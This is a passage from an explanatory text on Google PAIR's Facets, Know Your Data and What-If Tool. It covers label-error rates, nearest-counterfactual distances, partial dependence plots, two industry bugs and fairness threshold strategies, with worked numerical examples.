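Five crowd workers then reviewed each suspected label error or, in the two largest datasets, each one in a random sample. They chose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the given label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it.

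| Dataset | Flagged | Checked by workers | Confirmed as errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 275 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 1,870 | about 10% |

The average error rate across all ten datasets was at least 3.3%, so the frog was not an isolated case, though CIFAR-10 was one of the cleaner datasets. Only 18 of its 54 confirmed errors were like the frog, where most workers agreed on the model's label instead. For 32 of the others, no answer won a majority. QuickDraw comes from the drawing game that Wexler used in another demonstration, in which Dive showed which sketches of faces a classifier failed to recognize. QuickDraw's error rate is about one in ten, so some failures on data like these are probably the fault of the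 person who drew the picture.

These figures are low estimates, because the algorithm misses some errors. Experts examined 1,934 ImageNet pictures and found wrong labels on 41% of those the algorithm had flagged and 16% of those it hadn't. Since it had left 89% of ImageNet unflagged, the researchers estimated the true error rate at about 20%. Most of the errors it missed were pictures that fitted two labels equally well, and only 3.2% of the unflagged pictures clearly belonged to the model's suggested class.

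Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on the mislabelled pictures alone, the top model fell to 29th after correction, and ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes. That would be a strong reason to debug data, but part of the reversal may be due to how they chose the pictures. They used ResNet-50 to flag pictures that might be mislabelled, and counted a picture as correctable when workers preferred ResNet-50's label to the given one. This favours ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to second, and perhaps similar models such as ResNet-18.

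### What a person adds

Ranking saves a lot of time. The crowd workers spent about five seconds on each ImageNet picture. At that speed, one person could check the 275 suspect images in CIFAR-10 in 23 minutes and all 10,000 test images in 14 hours, but the 50 million QuickDraw sketches would take eight years of working nonstop. People can't check a dataset that large by browsing, and even the frog wasn't found purely by browsing, since the model's predictions had already narrowed the search.

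A person still has to check which flagged labels are wrong. Four out of five of the labels flagged as errors in CIFAR-10 were actually correct, as were about half of those flagged across the ten datasets. Confident learning tended to make mistakes on unusual pictures, such as a close-up of part of a sewing machine or a runway seen from inside a cockpit. Crowd workers also made mistakes, accepting the model's suggested label for some pictures where the experts, who spent 67 seconds on each, decided that neither it nor the original label fitted.

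People can also notice faults that nobody has written an algorithm to find. Confident learning detects only wrong labels, so it wouldn't flag a column of ages full of zeros. While preparing the data, Northcutt and colleagues came across duplicate images in one collection and duplicate classes in ImageNet, where "crane" appears twice.

Google's Know Your Data, introduced in 2021, combined counting and looking more closely than Facets did. It calculated how often two attributes of an image occurred together and compared the result with chance. If $n_A$ of $N$ images have one attribute and $n_B$ have the other, the number expected to have both by chance is $n_A n_B/N$. *A Dataset Exploration Case Study with Know Your Data* (Díaz and Denton, 2021) applied the tool to COCO Captions, a collection of over 300,000 images with five written descriptions each. "Attractive" occurred with words for men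 12 times, compared with about 60 expected by chance, and with words for women 2.62 times as often as expected.

The tool also let users click on a pair of words to see the images that had both. Díaz and Denton found that "old" and "running" rarely occurred together, which could suggest that the collection lacked active older people. When they opened the few images that did have both words, they found several locomotives and no older people, so the count had understated the problem.

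### Size limits and the end of the project

Facets could never display the enormous datasets that Wexler described. Overview handles large datasets better because the browser needs only the summary statistics, but the Python code that calculates them requires the whole dataset to fit in memory. The PyPI page directs users with larger datasets to a separate project that spreads the calculation over many machines.

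Dive sends every datapoint to the browser. According to the project's instructions, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, it can handle tens of thousands of datapoints. Pomikálek, in *Sharing Facets Dive Visualizations*, put the official limit at 10,000, confirmed that Dive could handle that many, and advised using fewer. Near the limit, the file took so long to load that impatient users might close the blank window. RARE Technologies cut each message in its newsgroup example to 1,000 characters to reduce the load, so a reader would miss anything odd after that point.

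Sampling a large dataset works well for finding common faults but can miss rare ones. If 1,000 records in a dataset of 100 million are corrupt, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing even one. Dive is therefore best for small datasets, or for a subset that another method has already picked out, such as the records flagged by confident learning.

According to the project's website, Dive has helped to detect classifier failures and systematic errors, but the site gives no details. Apart from the census labels and the frog, Google's only published evidence that Facets is useful is Wexler's remark that the company had got "great value" out of it.

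PAIR no longer maintains Facets. The last version of Overview's Python code, Google's *facets-overview 1.1.1* (2023), came out on 24 May 2023, and Ecosyste.ms gives the same date for the last change to the project as a whole. The project was archived on 27 July 2024, according to a banner on the GitHub page for contractorwolf's proposed change, *Feature/dynamically set sprite sizes*. It is now read-only, so people can still copy the code but can't report bugs or submit fixes. Facets also depends on HTML imports, a browser feature for which users have to load a substitute library.

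Facets probably wasn't archived for lack of interest. On PAIR's GitHub page, about 7,300 people have bookmarked it, roughly twice as many as the Language Interpretability Tool and seven times as many as the What-If Tool, neither of which is archived. Know Your Data, which supported only a small set of image datasets at launch, lasted an even shorter time. It was last changed in October 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Know Your Data*, and its code is now read-only too.

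## The What-If Tool, 2018 and 2019: changing an input to see what the model does

Facets can display predictions that a model has already made, but it can't run the model on a new input. With the What-If Tool, which PAIR released on 11 September 2018, an engineer can load a trained model and some data, change a value in one datapoint, press a button and get the new prediction. Wexler (2018) explained in the launch post, *The What-If Tool*, that people usually answered such "what if" questions by writing one-off code for a particular model, which took time and shut out non-programmers.

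The What-If Tool began as part of TensorBoard, the browser dashboard that comes with TensorFlow, and PAIR later made it work in notebooks too. It includes both parts of Facets, Overview and Dive. One tab shows Overview's tables of features. Another uses Dive to plot every datapoint, with a panel beside the plot for editing the one the user clicks on. The third tab lets the user compare the model's performance across groups and adjust its decision thresholds.

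### Why the designers left the model closed

The What-If Tool inspects models as black boxes, without using their internals. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) give two reasons for this in *The What-If Tool*, their paper on its design. People can't always get access to a model's internals, and a tool that doesn't need them works on almost any kind of model. The designers accepted that pictures of the internals would help users test hypotheses, but users would have had to write code specific to each model, which participants in the usability studies generally preferred not to do.

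According to the What-If Tool's *Getting Started in Notebooks*, the user can connect a model by supplying a Python function that accepts a list of datapoints and returns a list of predictions. For a regression model, which predicts a quantity such as a person's age, each prediction is one number. For a classifier, each prediction is a list of scores between 0 and 1, one for each class. The function's inputs and outputs have the same form whether the model is a neural network, a decision tree or a handwritten rule.

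Wexler and colleagues identified five needs during 15 months of work with users. Users wanted to test many hypotheses with very little code. They wanted visualizations to help them understand the model, with separate views of single datapoints, features and groups. They wanted to ask hypothetical questions, such as what would have to change in a datapoint to get a different outcome, without access to the model's internals. They also wanted to explore performance on groups defined by several features at once, such as older women, and to compare models, or different settings of the same model, before changing the training.

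The designers had first imagined a wide audience that included data journalists, activists and civil society groups. The tool removed the need to write code, but it still required a trained model and a matching dataset, which these people rarely have. Its users turned out to be students, data scientists, product managers and engineers who already knew some machine learning.

### Editing one person's record

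Wexler and colleagues demonstrate the tool on the census data, using 500 test records and two models that predict income. One is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The other is a neural network, which passes the features through several layers of calculation, so a feature's effect can depend on its own value and on the other features. Each model predicts a high income if its score is at least 0.5.

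With two models loaded, the tool opens on a scatter plot with one model's score on each axis. The farther a person is from the diagonal, the more the models disagree about them. Wexler and colleagues chose a person far from the diagonal, to whom the neural network gave a score of 0.336, a prediction of low income, while the linear classifier predicted high income. This person had reported $3,411 in capital gains, the profit from selling assets such as shares.

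They raised the capital gains to $20,000, left everything else unchanged and ran the models again. The neural network's score jumped to 0.991, so it now agreed with the linear classifier, which predicted high income both before and after the edit. However, the neural network does not always give higher scores to people with higher capital gains. A single edit can't show this because it compares only two values of a feature.

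### Finding the nearest counterfactual

When editing a datapoint, the user has to guess which feature matters. The tool can also search the loaded data for the most similar datapoint that gets a different prediction, which PAIR calls the nearest counterfactual. For a model with more than two classes, any other class counts as different. For a regression model, the prediction has to differ by at least a threshold. The What-If Tool's *Find a Counterfactual* gives the default threshold as one standard deviation of the predictions.

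To measure similarity, the tool calculates a distance for each feature and combines them. For datapoints $x$ and $y$, the distance on feature $j$ is

$$d_j = \begin{cases} |x_j-y_j|/\sigma_j & \text{if the feature is numeric} \\ 0 & \text{if it is a category and } x_j = y_j \\ \sum_v p_{j,v}^2 & \text{if it is a category and } x_j \neq y_j \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the feature's standard deviation across the dataset and $p_{j,v}$ is the share of datapoints with the value $v$. Dividing by the standard deviation puts years and dollars on a common scale. The sum in the last line is the probability that two randomly drawn datapoints have the same value. The default total is the L1 norm, $\sum_j d_j$, and the user can switch to the L2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_j d_j^2}$.

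According to a profile of the census data by YData, a maker of data-profiling software, age has a standard deviation of 13.64 years, so a gap of three years counts as 3/13.64, or 0.22. The profile lists 21,790 men and 10,771 women among the 32,561 people, so the probability that two people chosen at random share a sex is $0.669^2 + 0.331^2$, or 0.56. The same calculation for occupation, which has 14 values and no dominant one, gives about 0.10.

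Suppose the chosen person is a 42-year-old salesman with a predicted low income, and three otherwise identical people have predicted high incomes.

| Candidate | Differences | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesman, 46 | age (0.29) | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Manager, male, 45 | age (0.22), occupation (0.10) | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Saleswoman, 42 | sex (0.56) | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The L1 norm selects the older salesman, and the L2 norm selects the manager, because squaring makes two small differences count for less than one medium one. Both norms rank the saleswoman last, so a user who looked only at the nearest counterfactual wouldn't find out from this search if the model's prediction depended on sex.

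The formula gives some differences much more weight than others. A change of occupation counts the same as a 1.3-year difference in age, a change of sex the same as 7.6 years, and a change of race the same as ten years. A mismatch counts for less when two people drawn at random are likely to differ on that feature, as they are on occupation but not on race, since most people in the data are white. These weights come from the data alone and don't reflect how heavily the model relies on each feature.

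This may explain a pattern in Google's examples. In Wexler's launch post, the nearest counterfactual has a different occupation from the chosen person and differs slightly in age. The same two features differ in the What-If Tool's *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data*, which uses a linear classifier. Occupation may well matter to these models, but the search also favours it because it is a category with many values. The search would likewise favour the officer's identity in a model of police searches that MIT students examined with the tool. An engineer who sees the same feature recur across counterfactuals should change it by hand in several records to check whether it flips the prediction.

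According to the What-If Tool's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the default distance also ignores any feature that is unique to each datapoint, such as a photograph or a long text. Wexler (2019) announced version 1.4 in *What-If Tool 1.4 released* in September 2019. It lets users write their own distance function, which can compare such features. One of its demonstrations compares face pictures by their average colour.

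Other software creates a counterfactual instead of looking for one in the loaded data. Alibi, a Python library for explaining models, starts from the chosen input and searches for a new one that changes the prediction while staying as close as possible to the original. This can give a closer match, but the result may describe a person who could not exist. The What-If Tool always returns a real record, so its match can only be as close as the loaded data allow. Wexler and colleagues' 500 records were about 3% of the census test data, so closer matches may have existed among the rest.

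For the person with $3,411 in capital gains, the neural network's nearest counterfactual was slightly younger, worked more hours a week and had no capital gains. The model predicted a high income for this counterfactual, which is surprising because raising the first person's gains to $20,000 had also changed the prediction to high income. The extra hours might explain the result, but the counterfactual differs in three features, so we can't tell from it which of them changed the prediction.

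### Partial dependence plots

To settle the matter, Wexler and colleagues needed the neural network's scores for many amounts of capital gains, with everything else held fixed. A partial dependence plot, a method that the statistician J. H. Friedman proposed in 2001, according to Alibi's *Partial Dependence*, charts exactly this. For a chosen datapoint $x$ and a feature $j$, the tool plots

$$g(v) = f(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ replaced by } v)$$

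where $f$ is the model. For a numeric feature, it uses ten evenly spaced values of $v$ between the smallest and largest in the data, and for a category it uses the most common values. The plot is the same as ten edits by hand, but it takes one click and covers every suitable feature at once.

In the neural network's plot for capital gains, the score is high for people with no gains, lower for those with small gains and high again for those with large ones. The example in the What-If Tool's *Visualize Partial Dependence Plots* shows the score falling between $0 and $3,000. The person with $3,411 was close to the lowest point of the plot, so raising or lowering their gains increased the score. The edit and the counterfactual were both right, but it was a mistake to assume the score followed a steady trend between them.

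The linear classifier can't produce such a curve because it multiplies capital gains by a single weight. Its score can only rise or only fall as capital gains increase, and here it rises. This difference probably accounts for much of the models' disagreement about the chosen person.

The distribution of capital gains, shown in the tool's Features tab, may explain the dip. About 90% of the people reported gains of exactly zero, and most of the others reported very low or very high amounts. In its guide, PAIR hypothesizes that the neural network learned to treat zero as uninformative and small gains as a sign of low income. The plot fits this hypothesis but doesn't test it, since other ways of combining the features could produce the same curve. PAIR leaves open whether the behaviour is a fault, which depends on what the model is for.

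A plot with ten points can also miss a dip like this one. Capital gains in the full census data run from $0 to $99,999, according to SCI2S, a Spanish research group that distributes a copy of the data. Ten evenly spaced values across that range are $11,111 apart. If the tool plotted only those values, it would draw a straight line from $0 to $11,111 and miss the dip at $3,000. The user can narrow the range by hand, and should do so for any feature with a few extreme values.

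The tool also offers a global version of the plot, which averages the predictions for all $n$ loaded datapoints:

$$\bar{g}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x^{(i)} \text{ with } x^{(i)}_j \text{ replaced by } v).$$

Most software uses the name "partial dependence" only for this average. In the manual for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* lists the curve for a single datapoint separately, as individual conditional expectation.

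A flat global plot doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature, because averaging the individual curves can cancel out opposite effects. Suppose that raising a feature moves the score from 0.3 to 0.7 for half the people and from 0.7 to 0.3 for the other half. The feature is very important to the model, but its global plot is flat at 0.5. Flat plots for many individual datapoints are much better evidence that the model ignores a feature, and they led to the discovery of one of the two bugs that Wexler and colleagues report from industry.

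### A feature that never reached the model

A machine-learning researcher at a large technology company wanted to know how different features affected a regression model that was already in production. The researcher loaded the model and a random sample of 2,000 datapoints from the test data, then edited the features of several datapoints by hand to see how the predictions changed. After a while the researcher switched to partial dependence plots.

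One feature's plot was flat for every datapoint the researcher opened, although the researcher had expected the feature to have a large effect. A bug in the code around the model was keeping the feature from reaching the model in production, a case of training-serving skew. The bug had existed for some time and was hurting the model's performance without anyone noticing.

Wexler and colleagues don't explain why earlier tests missed the bug, but those tests probably didn't use the serving code. Engineers normally score a model on test data with the code they used for training, so if the fault was only in the serving code, the feature was present during the tests and the scores were good. In production, the model still produced plausible numbers without the feature, and nobody had correct answers at hand to compare them with. Facets might not have helped either. If the production records contained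 the feature and the code dropped it just before passing them to the model, Overview's charts for the two datasets would look the same.

A simple automated test could have caught this bug. An engineer can write perhaps ten lines of code that change each feature in turn for a few hundred datapoints and flag any feature that never affects the model's prediction. But somebody has to think of writing the test. The researcher did not suspect a bug and found it only because the tool plotted every feature, including ones that nobody had a question about. Version 1.4 later added a button that sorts the plots by how much they vary, with the most influential features at the top, so a fault of this kind would appear at the bottom.

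### A health model with its measurements swapped

The other bug involved two versions of a model that predicted a health measurement for a patient. The inputs included an earlier measurement and the time since then. Engineers had trained the newer version on newer data and had slightly changed the code that prepared the features for that data. A software engineer at a large technology company loaded both versions into the What-If Tool to compare them.

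The older model's predictions were almost always higher than the newer model's. To find out why, the engineer plotted the value to be predicted against the patient's initial measurement in each model's training data. In the older data, the value to be predicted was almost always larger than the initial measurement, a pattern the engineer hadn't expected and that the newer data didn't show. The cause was a bug in the older feature-preparation code that swapped the first and last measurements, so the older model had been learning to predict a patient's earlier measurement from the later one.

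Ordinary testing couldn't reveal this because the same code had prepared the training, validation and test data. The engineer told Wexler and colleagues that the error metrics had looked reasonable and that the model "was just solving a different problem".

Suppose a measurement falls by 5 points between visits, for example from 80 to 75. With the values swapped, the model receives 75 and learns to predict 80, so it learns to add 5. The test data are swapped too, so the model's error on them is zero and the test doesn't reveal the problem. When a real patient has a reading of 80, the later reading doesn't exist yet, so there is nothing to swap, and the model predicts 85. The true value at the next visit is 75, so the prediction is off by 10, twice the change the model was meant to forecast.

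Comparing the models gave only a first clue, that the older model's predictions were high relative to the newer model's. An engineer could have noticed the same gap by comparing the two models' average predictions in a spreadsheet. The plot that pointed to the fault contains no predictions, so Facets Dive could have drawn it a year earlier. The What-If Tool helped by putting the predictions and the data on one screen, so the engineer could go straight from an odd result to its source.

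Both cases are real failures that people who knew their models well had missed, so they are better evidence than a demonstration on census data. They are still anecdotes, told by the tool's designers, about unnamed users at an unnamed company. Wexler and colleagues don't report how much either model improved after the fix, or how many people used the tool and found nothing. In the launch post, Wexler also mentions a Google team whose model was ignoring an entire feature because of a bug, but this may be the same bug as the researcher's, so it shouldn't count as a third case.

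### Records of people who could not exist

Changing one feature and holding the others fixed can produce an impossible combination. In the census data, sex is strongly tied to relationship, a feature with values such as "Husband" and "Wife". If a user changes only the sex in a married man's record, the model receives a record of a female husband. The training data had few or no such records, so the model's score is close to a guess. Even if the prediction changes a lot, the user can't conclude that the model treats men and women differently in cases that actually occur.

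Partial dependence plots create these records in bulk. The scikit-learn manual explains that the plots assume the feature of interest is independent of the others, and that because this is often untrue, they create "absurd data points". A global plot for age, for example, sets every person's age to each value in turn, including the lowest, which produces 17-year-olds who are widowed or have doctorates.

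Tied features can also hide an effect. The census data record schooling twice, as a label such as "Bachelors" and as a number from 1 to 16. If a model uses both, changing the label from a high-school diploma to a master's degree leaves the number at the high-school level. The prediction then moves less than it would if both changed. An engineer who looks at the two plots separately could conclude that education matters little to a model that relies on it heavily.

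Wexler and colleagues say the What-If Tool handles related features better than Prospector, an earlier system for partial dependence plots, which they describe as relying on features being unrelated. The What-If Tool helps by letting users divide the data by two related features at once, but its partial dependence plots still vary one feature at a time, so they have the same weakness. The best safeguards are to edit related features together and to look for a real datapoint similar to the edited one. The nearest counterfactual is useful here because it is a real record.

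### The model's behaviour and causes in the world

Editing an input shows how the model responds to a different record, not what would happen to a person whose circumstances changed. In PAIR's census walkthrough, a 42-year-old gets a score of 0.472. Changing the age to 48 raises the score to 0.510, and the prediction becomes high income. This doesn't mean the person's income will pass $50,000 within six years, because the model was trained on different people of different ages in 1994, not on the same people over time. The walkthrough points out that the linear classifier's score keeps rising with age even though people tend to earn less after retirement.

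The neural network gives a higher score for zero capital gains than for $3,411, so reading the plot causally would lead to the absurd conclusion that people could raise their income by giving away $3,411.

Wexler and colleagues acknowledge that the word "counterfactual" may cause confusion, because the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others use it differently. In Pearl's work, a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if a cause had been different, and working it out requires a model of which things cause which. For example, Wexler and colleagues suggest asking about a bank's model whether a woman would have got a loan if she were male. In the What-If Tool, the user changes one word in her record and reruns the model. Under Pearl's definition, an answer would also have to account for how her occupation, working hours and income might have been different.

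The narrower question can still be the right one. If a bank uses the model to decide loans, the score determines the decision, so an applicant whose prediction flips when one word changes has good grounds for complaint. But an unchanged prediction doesn't prove that the model is fair to women, because the model may rely on other features that tend to differ between women and men.

### How much data the tool can hold

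The What-If Tool does its drawing and most of its calculation in the user's browser. This makes exploration fast and keeps confidential records off other companies' servers, but it limits the size of the dataset. Wexler and colleagues put the limit on an ordinary laptop at about 100,000 datapoints for tables with 10 to 100 features, and about 2,000 for small images of 78 by 64 pixels.

PAIR's later figures for how many datapoints the tool can handle differ. In *WIT 1.8.0 launched*, Wexler (2021) announced a tenfold increase, to hundreds of thousands of datapoints for simple tables. The tool's FAQ gives the same number but only a few hundred for images, while its notebook guide gives a general figure of about 10,000. The size of each datapoint probably accounts for some of the difference.

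Partial dependence plots add computation because the model has to make a new prediction for every value plotted. A global plot of one numeric feature at ten values for 5,000 people takes 50,000 predictions, and plots for a dozen such features take 600,000. A linear classifier can make that many predictions quickly, but a large neural network could need hours.

An engineer with millions of records must therefore work with a sample, as with Dive. Both industry bugs affected every datapoint, so 2,000 records were plenty to expose the missing feature. If a sample misses a rare fault, editing records is little help, because the engineer would have no reason to create the affected kind of person by hand.

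### Letting in some of the model's internals

PAIR soon loosened the black-box rule. In November 2019, Wexler's *What-If Tool 1.5 released* announced a version that accepts attributions, which are scores for how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The user's own function calculates them and returns them with the predictions. Some attribution methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, but others, such as integrated gradients, use its internal calculations to measure how its output responds to tiny changes in each feature.

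When attributions are available, the tool sorts and colours a datapoint's features by them, and the user can score the model separately on the datapoints where a certain feature had a large attribution. The tool can also find the nearest counterfactual by comparing two people's attributions instead of their feature values. A person with no capital gains and one with gains of $2,000 are close together by the ordinary distance, because a few gains near $100,000 inflate the standard deviation. The neural network treats the two very differently, and their attributions could reflect that. Comparing attributions partly makes up for the fact that the ordinary distance ignores the model, but the result is then only as good as the attribution method the user chose.

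## Comparing groups and setting thresholds with the What-If Tool

The What-If Tool's Performance + Fairness tab scores a model on each group, so an engineer can find out whether it serves some groups worse than others. The engineer first selects the feature that holds the correct answers, such as whether each person earned more than $50,000. The tool then shows the model's accuracy, its confusion matrix and the percentages of false positives (people the model wrongly predicts to have a high income) and false negatives (high earners it misses).

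### Slicing by one feature or two

The engineer can split these results by one feature, such as sex, or by two at once, such as sex and race. To explain why users need to combine features, Wexler and colleagues cite Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru of three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All three did worst on women with darker skin.

Slicing by one feature can hide poor accuracy in a group defined by two. Suppose a classifier is 98% accurate on lighter-skinned men, darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned women, but only 70% accurate on darker-skinned women, and the four groups are the same size. Its accuracy is then 84% for women overall and for darker-skinned people overall, so neither slice reveals the 70% accuracy for darker-skinned women.

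Slicing by more features doesn't help a group that is missing from the data. Wexler and colleagues mention a report by NIST, the US standards agency, on how well software classified the gender of people of different ethnicities. The report used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

Accuracy can also be a poor guide to which group is better off. In the What-If Tool's census walkthrough, which uses 5,000 test records, the linear classifier is more accurate on women than on men, but it predicts a high income for only 10% of women, compared with 28% of men. Few women in these data have high incomes, so predicting a low income for a woman is usually right. In Wexler and colleagues' smaller sample, 18 of the 161 women were high earners, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be 89% accurate for women. It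 would be 71% accurate for men.

### Thresholds and the cost of each error

The threshold, the lowest score that counts as a "yes", starts at 0.5. With a lower threshold, the model finds more of the real high earners but also produces more false positives. The tool draws this trade-off as an ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate (the share of real positives the model finds) against the false positive rate (the share of real negatives it wrongly flags) at every threshold.

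Choosing a point on the curve requires a judgement about which error is worse. Google PAIR's *Relationship Between Cost Ratio and Thresholds* gives the example of a model that decides whether a new hospital patient needs intensive care. A false positive wastes money, while a false negative may endanger the patient's life. The user expresses this judgement as the cost ratio $r$, the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative, and the tool looks for the threshold that minimises

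$$r \times \text{false positives} + \text{false negatives}.$$

If a score $p$ were an accurate probability, $r$ would determine the best threshold. Saying "yes" has an expected cost of $r(1-p)$ and saying "no" has an expected cost of $p$, so "yes" has the lower expected cost when $p$ is above $r/(1+r)$. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt simulate a bank that earns $300 on each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default. Its cost ratio is 700/300, or about 2.33, so it should lend only to people with at least a 70% chance of repaying.

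Real scores are rarely so accurate. The formula gives thresholds of 0.5 for a cost ratio of 1 and 0.67 for a ratio of 2, but in the census walkthrough the tool set them at 0.4 and 0.77. Moving from 0.5 to 0.4 improved accuracy by almost nothing, with the model right about 82% of the time at both thresholds. When many thresholds perform about equally well, small chance variations in the data can determine which one comes out best.

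### Five ways to set thresholds for groups

The What-If Tool has five strategies for setting thresholds once the user has sliced the data. Four of them appeared earlier in Wattenberg and colleagues' loan simulation, which Wexler and colleagues wanted to generalise.

- Single threshold applies one threshold to everybody, the one with the lowest total cost.
- Group thresholds gives each group the threshold with the lowest cost for that group.
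- Demographic parity sets thresholds so that the model says "yes" to the same share of each group.
- Equal opportunity sets thresholds so that the model says "yes" to the same share of the real positives in each group.
- Equal accuracy sets thresholds so that the model is right about the same share of each group.

Many sets of thresholds can satisfy any one of the last three rules, so the tool searches for the set with the fewest errors, weighted by the cost ratio. For demographic parity, it tries every threshold from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 for one group and, for each, finds the threshold in every other group that gives the closest share of positive predictions.

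Suppose a bank scores 100 applicants from group A, of whom 50 would repay a loan, and 100 from group B, of whom 20 would.

| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1 | 70 | 4 |

With a cost ratio of 1, the five strategies give five different answers.

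| Strategy | Threshold (A, B) | Approved (A, B) | Repayers approved (A, B) | Accuracy (A, B) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 0.7, 0.7 | 50%, 10% | 80%, 40% | 80%, 86% | 34 |
| Group thresholds | 0.7, 0.5 | 50%, 20% | 80%, 70% | 80%, 88% | 32 |
| Demographic parity | 0.9, 0.3 | 30%, 30% | 50%, 80% | 70%, 82% | 48 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.7, 0.3 | 50%, 30% | 80%, 80% | 80%, 82% | 38 |
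| Equal accuracy | 0.7, above 0.9 | 50%, 0% | 80%, 0% | 80%, 80% | 40 |

The single threshold gives applicants with equal scores the same decision, but it approves 80% of the people in group A who would repay and only 40% of those in group B. The scores understate how reliable group B is in the middle of the range, where 6 of 10 applicants with a score of 0.5 would repay, compared with 5 of 15 in group A. Weinberger's *Playing with AI Fairness*, written during his residency at PAIR, suggests that this could happen if a model marked women down for gaps in their work history that come from maternity leave. Separate thresholds can correct for this.

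Since 80 of the 100 people in group B would default, refusing all of them loans is right 80% of the time, which matches the accuracy for group A. An engineer who checked only that the two accuracies matched would not notice that the bank had stopped lending to group B.

All the strategies except the single threshold require the system to know each applicant's group when it makes a decision, and the law may forbid a lender from using that information.

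### What the "equal opportunity" button equalises

Wexler and colleagues define equal opportunity differently from the list above, as similar percentages of correct predictions among the datapoints that the model predicts to be positive. This percentage is precision, here the share of approved applicants who repay. The term "equal opportunity" comes from a 2016 paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro. Wattenberg and colleagues, who include Hardt, explain that it means an equal true positive rate, the share of people able to repay who get a loan.

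The two definitions can lead to different decisions. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 for both groups gives equal precision, because 40 of the 50 approved applicants in group A repay, as do 8 of the 10 in group B. The bank would have nothing to fix under Wexler and colleagues' wording, but under Hardt's definition it turns away most of the applicants in group B who would repay, and should lower that group's threshold to 0.3.

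The software most likely uses Hardt's definition. Robinson (2019), in *Building ML models for everyone*, a Google Cloud tutorial on the tool, states that the strategy ensures an equal true positive rate across slices. Weinberger's post is less clear. It first describes equal loan rates among the good risks, which is Hardt's definition, but later describes the system as being wrong equally often for each gender about the people it approves, which is the other definition. Users can check this on their own data by pressing the button, dividing the true positives in each confusion matrix by the actual positives, and comparing the results.

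Wattenberg and colleagues give another argument for Hardt's definition. If a model is less certain about one group, members of that group normally bear the burden by being wrongly refused. Requiring an equal true positive rate shifts that burden to whoever built the scoring system, which gives them a reason to improve it.

### Why the criteria conflict

Usually no set of thresholds can satisfy all the criteria at once. Let $\pi$ be the share of a group that would repay, $t$ the true positive rate and $s$ the share of the group that the bank approves. Then

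$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\, t}{s}.$$

If two groups have the same $t$ and the same $s$ but a different $\pi$, their precision must differ. Suppose the bank in the example approved 30% of each group, including 60% of the repayers in each. All 30 approved applicants in group A would repay, but only 12 of the 30 in group B would. Even a perfect model, which approved only and all the people who would repay, would violate demographic parity, because it would approve 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

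Two fairness criteria can sometimes hold together, but satisfying both can create another disparity between groups. In the admissions example in Google's *Fairness*, a lesson on equality of opportunity, 35 of the 80 majority applicants and 15 of the 20 minority applicants are qualified. A college that admits 40% of the qualified people in each group, and nobody else, takes 14 majority and 6 minority applicants. This satisfies equal opportunity, but the college admits 17.5% of all majority applicants and 30% of all minority applicants. It could raise the majority's rate to 30% by also admitting ten unqualified applicants from that group. That would satisfy demographic parity as well, but the college would be admitting unqualified people from only one group.

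The conflict can arise even when both groups are equally likely to repay, as in Wattenberg and colleagues' simulation, where blue and orange people differ only in how their credit scores are distributed. Demographic parity gives both groups the same number of loans, but among customers who would repay, fewer blue than orange people get one.

The right criterion depends on what the decision is for. Robinson uses a model that predicts whether a house in Ames, Iowa, will sell for more than $160,000, only to demonstrate the tool's buttons. Under demographic parity, a house with an attached garage needs a score of 0.99 to count as expensive, while any other house needs 0.52. Houses with attached garages probably do sell for more, and if so, these thresholds would make the predictions worse without protecting anyone. In a decision about loans or jobs, a difference between groups may reflect past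 discrimination, so the case for overriding it is much stronger.

### Thresholds that rest on eighteen women

Wexler and colleagues show the effect of demographic parity on 500 census records, of 339 men and 161 women. The tool raised the men's threshold to about 0.75 and lowered the women's to between 0.3 and 0.4. The neural network then predicted a high income for 41 men and 19 women, about 12% of each group.

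Of the people in the data, 97 men and 18 women were actually high earners. The network correctly identified 37 of the men (38%) and 12 of the women (67%). So with the share of positive predictions equalised, the network was much more likely to miss high-earning men than high-earning women, which shows the conflict from the previous example in real data.

These percentages are rough, especially for women. If three of the 12 women had scored slightly lower, the women's rate would have been 50% instead of 67%. Standard 95% confidence intervals run from about 44% to 84% for the women and 29% to 48% for the men. The difference between the two rates is probably real, but it could be small or very large. Slicing by race as well would make the estimates much rougher. If about a sixth of the women were not white, as in the walkthrough's data, that slice would contain only about three high earners.

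The tool also fits its thresholds to the loaded records and displays the results on the same records. A match between groups therefore shows that the search worked, but not that the match will hold for new records. Even if the two thresholds were exactly right for the whole population, a new sample of 339 men and 161 women would typically have a gap of around three percentage points in positive predictions. If the thresholds equalised the true positive rate at 50%, the typical gap in that rate would be about 13 points, because the rate for women is calculated from only 18 people.

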